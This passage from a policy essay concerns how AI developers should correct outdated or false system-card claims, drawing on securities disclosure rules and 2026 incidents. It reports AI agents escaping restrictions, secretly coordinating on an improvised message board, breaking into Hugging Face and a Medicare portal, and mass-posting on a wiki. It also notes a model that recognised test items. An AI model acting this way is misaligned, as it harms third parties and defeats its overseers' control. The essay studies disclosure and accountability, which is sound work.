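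If investors had relied on both documents, almost any court would require Larkfield to correct the brochure, but whether it had to update the card might depend on where they sued. This distinction doesn't matter to customers, who rely on the card for as long as they use the model. Larkfield should therefore keep every material claim current until it withdraws Wren 3.

When a listed company concludes that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has published, it must announce this within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for current reports. The restated figures may take months to produce, so investors can learn that the published figures are unreliable long before the corrected ones are ready.

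A company must report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The SEC requires it to make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

Auditors treat a restatement as a sign of a material weakness in a company's controls, and managers have to reconsider whether they were right to call those controls effective.

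If an error was too small to matter in the old accounts, a company may revise the old figures in its next report without filing a Form 8-K. Accountants call this a "little r" restatement.

### The same sequence for a system card

Larkfield can use the same steps, except that the time limit should start when any employee or contractor has evidence against the claim. If it started when the company decided the claim was wrong, the company could take as long as it liked to decide without breaking the rule.

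| Step | Rule | What happens for Wren 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The person with the evidence reports it to the disclosure committee the same day | The testers report the new score on April 1 |
| Assessment | Within two working days, someone other than the claim's owner decides whether readers should stop relying on the claim | The controller finds that the card is out of date and the brochure is false |
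| Correction | Within four working days, Larkfield publishes a dated note above the original text, even if some facts are missing | The note appears on April 7 |
| Notice | On the same day, Larkfield writes to the readers whom the register names for that claim | Customers, government officials, Tarn and the cloud platforms that resell the model |
| Review | Within five working days, someone tests the control that should have caught the error | The tester asks why the brochure was not in the register |

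The correction might read:

> **April 7.** When we released Wren 3, we reported a score of 56 percent on our biological tasks with internet search, below our pass mark of 60, and said we had not settled whether it reaches the threshold. We have since rewritten and rerun the 30 tasks in which the model suspected a test. The new score, which we learned on April 1, is 62 percent, and we conclude that Wren 3 reaches the threshold. The stronger safeguards for that level have been in place since release. We have withdrawn a sales brochure that wrongly described the model as below the threshold.

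The sentence about April 1 lets readers calculate Larkfield's delay. Larkfield's contracts should require the cloud platforms to forward the notice to customers Larkfield cannot identify.

The review should treat the low first score as a measurement failure and the brochure as a control failure. The tester should search for other sales documents that the head of communications never brought to the committee.

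### Medicare: 29 days from knowing to telling

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 left unusually good records of who knew what and when. In the first, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government emails that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes.

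| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---:|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
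| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI did not know about the access for up to 54 days, and then knew for at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. The first delay was a monitoring failure, while the second resulted from a decision or the lack of one. OpenAI held back because it wanted more facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

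OpenAI also used a poor channel. It wrote to the agency's inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. A security mailbox is one of the preferred routes in OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers weaknesses its staff find in other organisations' software. That is sensible for reporting a flaw, but when a developer's own model has entered an organisation's system, the developer should call a named person there and get confirmation of receipt.

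Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. The agency took five days to confirm the weakness and nine to tell the prime minister's office. Its head of cybersecurity also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Information Age records no announcement by OpenAI in this period. Albanese broke the news, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

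The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reported that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report was not. His three criteria would make a good checklist for Larkfield's notices. OpenAI's email did describe what the model had reached and offer supporting evidence. The review found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact minor.

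The model was unreleased, so no system card covered it. The published claim most affected was in OpenAI's July 28 update on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote that, based on its review to date, it had found no other activity of similar severity, only "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. That was an honest report of its findings at the time, but by August 12 it was incomplete, because OpenAI now knew that a model had also entered a government system. The statement is a clear example of the disputed duty to update. Larkfield would have to add a line to it within four working days.

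### Hugging Face: one day or eight weeks

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the June 27 date of the alert.

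| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---:|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet against the rules and using an improvised message board | About 56 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 24 |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident | 16 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 10 to 8 |
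| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion without knowing its source | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 1 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 0 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 36 days after |

OpenAI told the public within a day of linking its agents to the attack, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents escaping their restrictions. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know what the team had seen in May, much as First American's executives had not known about the January security test. Under a rule that measures delay from when senior managers understand a problem, there would be almost no delay here.

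OpenAI acknowledged in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The independent review covers those signals in less detail. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out May and June, when somebody might have stopped the agents. Larkfield should let an outside reviewer choose the period it examines.

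A developer can also learn facts by telling a third party early. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and Hugging Face said it had already done so.

The intrusion raised doubts about several published claims:

| Claim | Where OpenAI made it | What the incident does to it |
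|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete cyberattack on its own in tests | Launch material, late June | Weakens it. Sol agents took part in a real intrusion, but a stronger internal model drove it, and the agents pooled their work |
| The GPT-5.6 models do not reach the "Critical" cyber level | Launch material, late June | Calls for a new assessment, since the original tests may have missed what cooperating agents can do |
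| Safeguards place barriers along the whole chain of steps that severe harm requires | Launch material, late June | Tests little of it, because OpenAI had switched off many of those safeguards |
| OpenAI's benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment" | Incident post, July 21 | Contradicts it. Agents had been getting out since May |

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reported the first claim, along with OpenAI's caution that no test can cover every real situation. Mowshowitz quotes the next two in *GPT-5.6*. The last is in the post where OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role. That post also described the escape, so few readers would have taken the phrase at face value. But the phrase was false when OpenAI wrote it, so the undisputed duty to correct applies.

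OpenAI handled that page well in one respect, by adding dated updates above the original text on July 28, July 29 and August 26. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not evidence of bad reporting, though silent ones would be. But none of the updates withdraws the phrase about isolation or refers back to the GPT-5.6 system card.

### Deadlines, and who hears

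Three sets of AI rules require developers to report incidents. The last column of this table shows when a report on the Medicare case would have been due if each rule had covered it and the reporting period had started on August 12. The table includes Form 8-K and OpenAI's own procedure for comparison.

| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Medicare report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or an authority that can respond to the danger | August 27 |
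| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | When the developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | August 15 |
| EU Code of Practice | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | August 17 |
| Form 8-K, for a cybersecurity incident | When the company decides that it is material | 4 business days | The public | August 18 |
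| OpenAI's procedure of September 2026 | When OpenAI has sorted the case | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | The public | August 20, August 28 or no fixed date |

OpenAI's notice of September 10 would have been late under every fixed deadline, but SB 53 probably did not cover the incident. A "critical safety incident" under that law involves death or injury, a catastrophic harm that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion might meet the last description, but a quiet entry into a statistics portal almost certainly does not. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues lists fuller reporting of serious incidents to government among the things California still has to fix.

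None of the three sets of AI rules makes the developer's report public. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. A confidential report therefore leaves the public claim uncorrected. The EU code comes closest to requiring a correction, since signatories must update their model report when they have grounds to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. But that report goes to the AI Office, so customers would still see the old summary. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to amend a published card. Repeating a claim that the company now knows is false would be a new false statement, but it is less clear that leaving the card online would be.

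Telling the regulator first is often right, because a public notice can expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar order for sensitive details about models that developers use internally, with publication after a short delay. Larkfield should include in any confidential report the register lines that the incident contradicts and the date on which it will correct them publicly. Without the register lines, an official may not know that a system card is now wrong.

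OpenAI's procedure does aim at the public. It came after outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written some 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which the company acknowledged it had not disclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had not followed the playbook for security incidents because it had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model acted against its developer's intentions (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Larkfield's trigger avoids this problem because it depends on whether a published claim is now in doubt, regardless of how the incident is classified.

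Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a case, and OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that complex cases involving third parties take the slowest track. The Medicare case could have taken that track, so the procedure might not have shortened OpenAI's most embarrassing delay. OpenAI gave six examples when it announced the procedure on September 16 but did not include the Medicare case, although it had emailed the agency six days earlier. An outside analyst told CBS News that the process was a step in the right direction but remained internal and voluntary (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

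### Corrections made in the open

Organisations that measure AI systems have shown how to correct a number without hiding the old one. In March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* cut METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's January table had given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. A full 20 percent cut would reduce that to 256, so anyone who had quoted the January figure could have been wrong by about an hour. Claims calculated from that table, such as how fast horizons double, also needed rechecking. The register should therefore record which claims depend on someone else's numbers.

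In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released a corrected second version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, but readers can tell from the version number which set a score belongs to.

Both organisations found it easier to be candid than a developer would, because neither was selling the models it had measured and METR does not have to withdraw a product when it lowers a time horizon estimate. Developers could still easily and cheaply use both organisations' methods in system cards.

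Developers more often publish a new document and leave the old one unchanged. On October 7 OpenAI reported a change to two models in a separate dated paper, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). This preserves the record, but customers who open the earlier card need a link to the newer paper. A better place for corrections is a change log like the one at the top of the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. Cards whose results came from Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, or from any other test environment that later proved faulty, also need a change-log entry, even if the developer concludes that the scores still stand.

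### What employees can do

A correction usually begins with an employee who has noticed a problem. Section 806 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies from retaliation when they report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules, even if they turn out to be wrong. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that they need not prove their employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the employer's action against them. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed, but OpenAI's generally lack it while the company stays private.

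SB 53 also covers private developers, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not protect a Larkfield salesperson who noticed the false brochure, though California's general whistleblower law might. Neither statute protects disclosures to the press.

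Confidentiality agreements can deter staff from reporting claims that prove wrong. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. An SEC rule prohibits anyone, including a private company, from hindering people's communication with the agency about possible securities violations, and SB 53 bars contracts that would stop covered staff from making protected reports. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* now offers anonymous channels and prohibits retaliation for concerns raised in good faith.

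None of these protections would clearly have helped in May 2026. The team that saw agents reaching the internet had no way to get its observation to the people who later needed it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team was afraid to speak. OpenAI's new procedure partly addresses this by letting employees who are overruled appeal to senior leadership. Larkfield's staff can appeal further, to the board committee, and its employment contracts should state that no confidentiality clause prevents them from doing so or from reporting to a regulator.

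### Does easy correction make companies careless?

If Larkfield can fix a card with a short note, its staff may check the first version less carefully. Accounting offers some support for this worry. In 2022 the SEC's acting chief accountant, Paul Munter, pointed out that "little r" revisions, a less prominent way to correct financial statements, had grown from 35 percent of restatements in 2005 to almost 76 percent in 2020. Companies may have been making smaller errors, but they also have a reason to judge an error small if they can then correct it quietly, and Munter warned them against bias in that judgment.

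Larkfield can prevent unannounced corrections by adding a dated note for every correction to a material claim, however small, and opening each new card with the number of corrections to the previous one. A correction shouldn't excuse a careless first statement. If the drafter never opened the test record, the review should record a control failure even if Larkfield fixed the sentence the next day.

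The opposite worry is that lawyers will advise against correcting anything. When a company admits that a statement was false, its share price may fall, and investors can use that fall to calculate their damages. The Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in the week the company published its technical report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Any sentence in the report might therefore become evidence.

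The University of Michigan's hospitals did not face the flood of lawsuits doctors had feared when, in the early 2000s, they began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop. The result may not carry over fully to AI developers, because patients with small injuries are easier to settle with than a state attorney general or thousands of shareholders.

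A developer's stronger reason to correct a false claim is that continuing to make it can help prove intent. On April 1 Larkfield has an outdated card and a false brochure, and it can probably show that the card, at least, was an honest account of what it knew. If it is still distributing the brochure in June, plaintiffs can use the testers' report to show that the company knew the brochure was false, which is the hardest thing to prove in a fraud case. Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive by reducing penalties for developers that correct a claim promptly and before anyone else exposes it. They would have to set a deadline that runs from when the first employee learns of the error, or companies would have a reason to keep bad news from senior staff.
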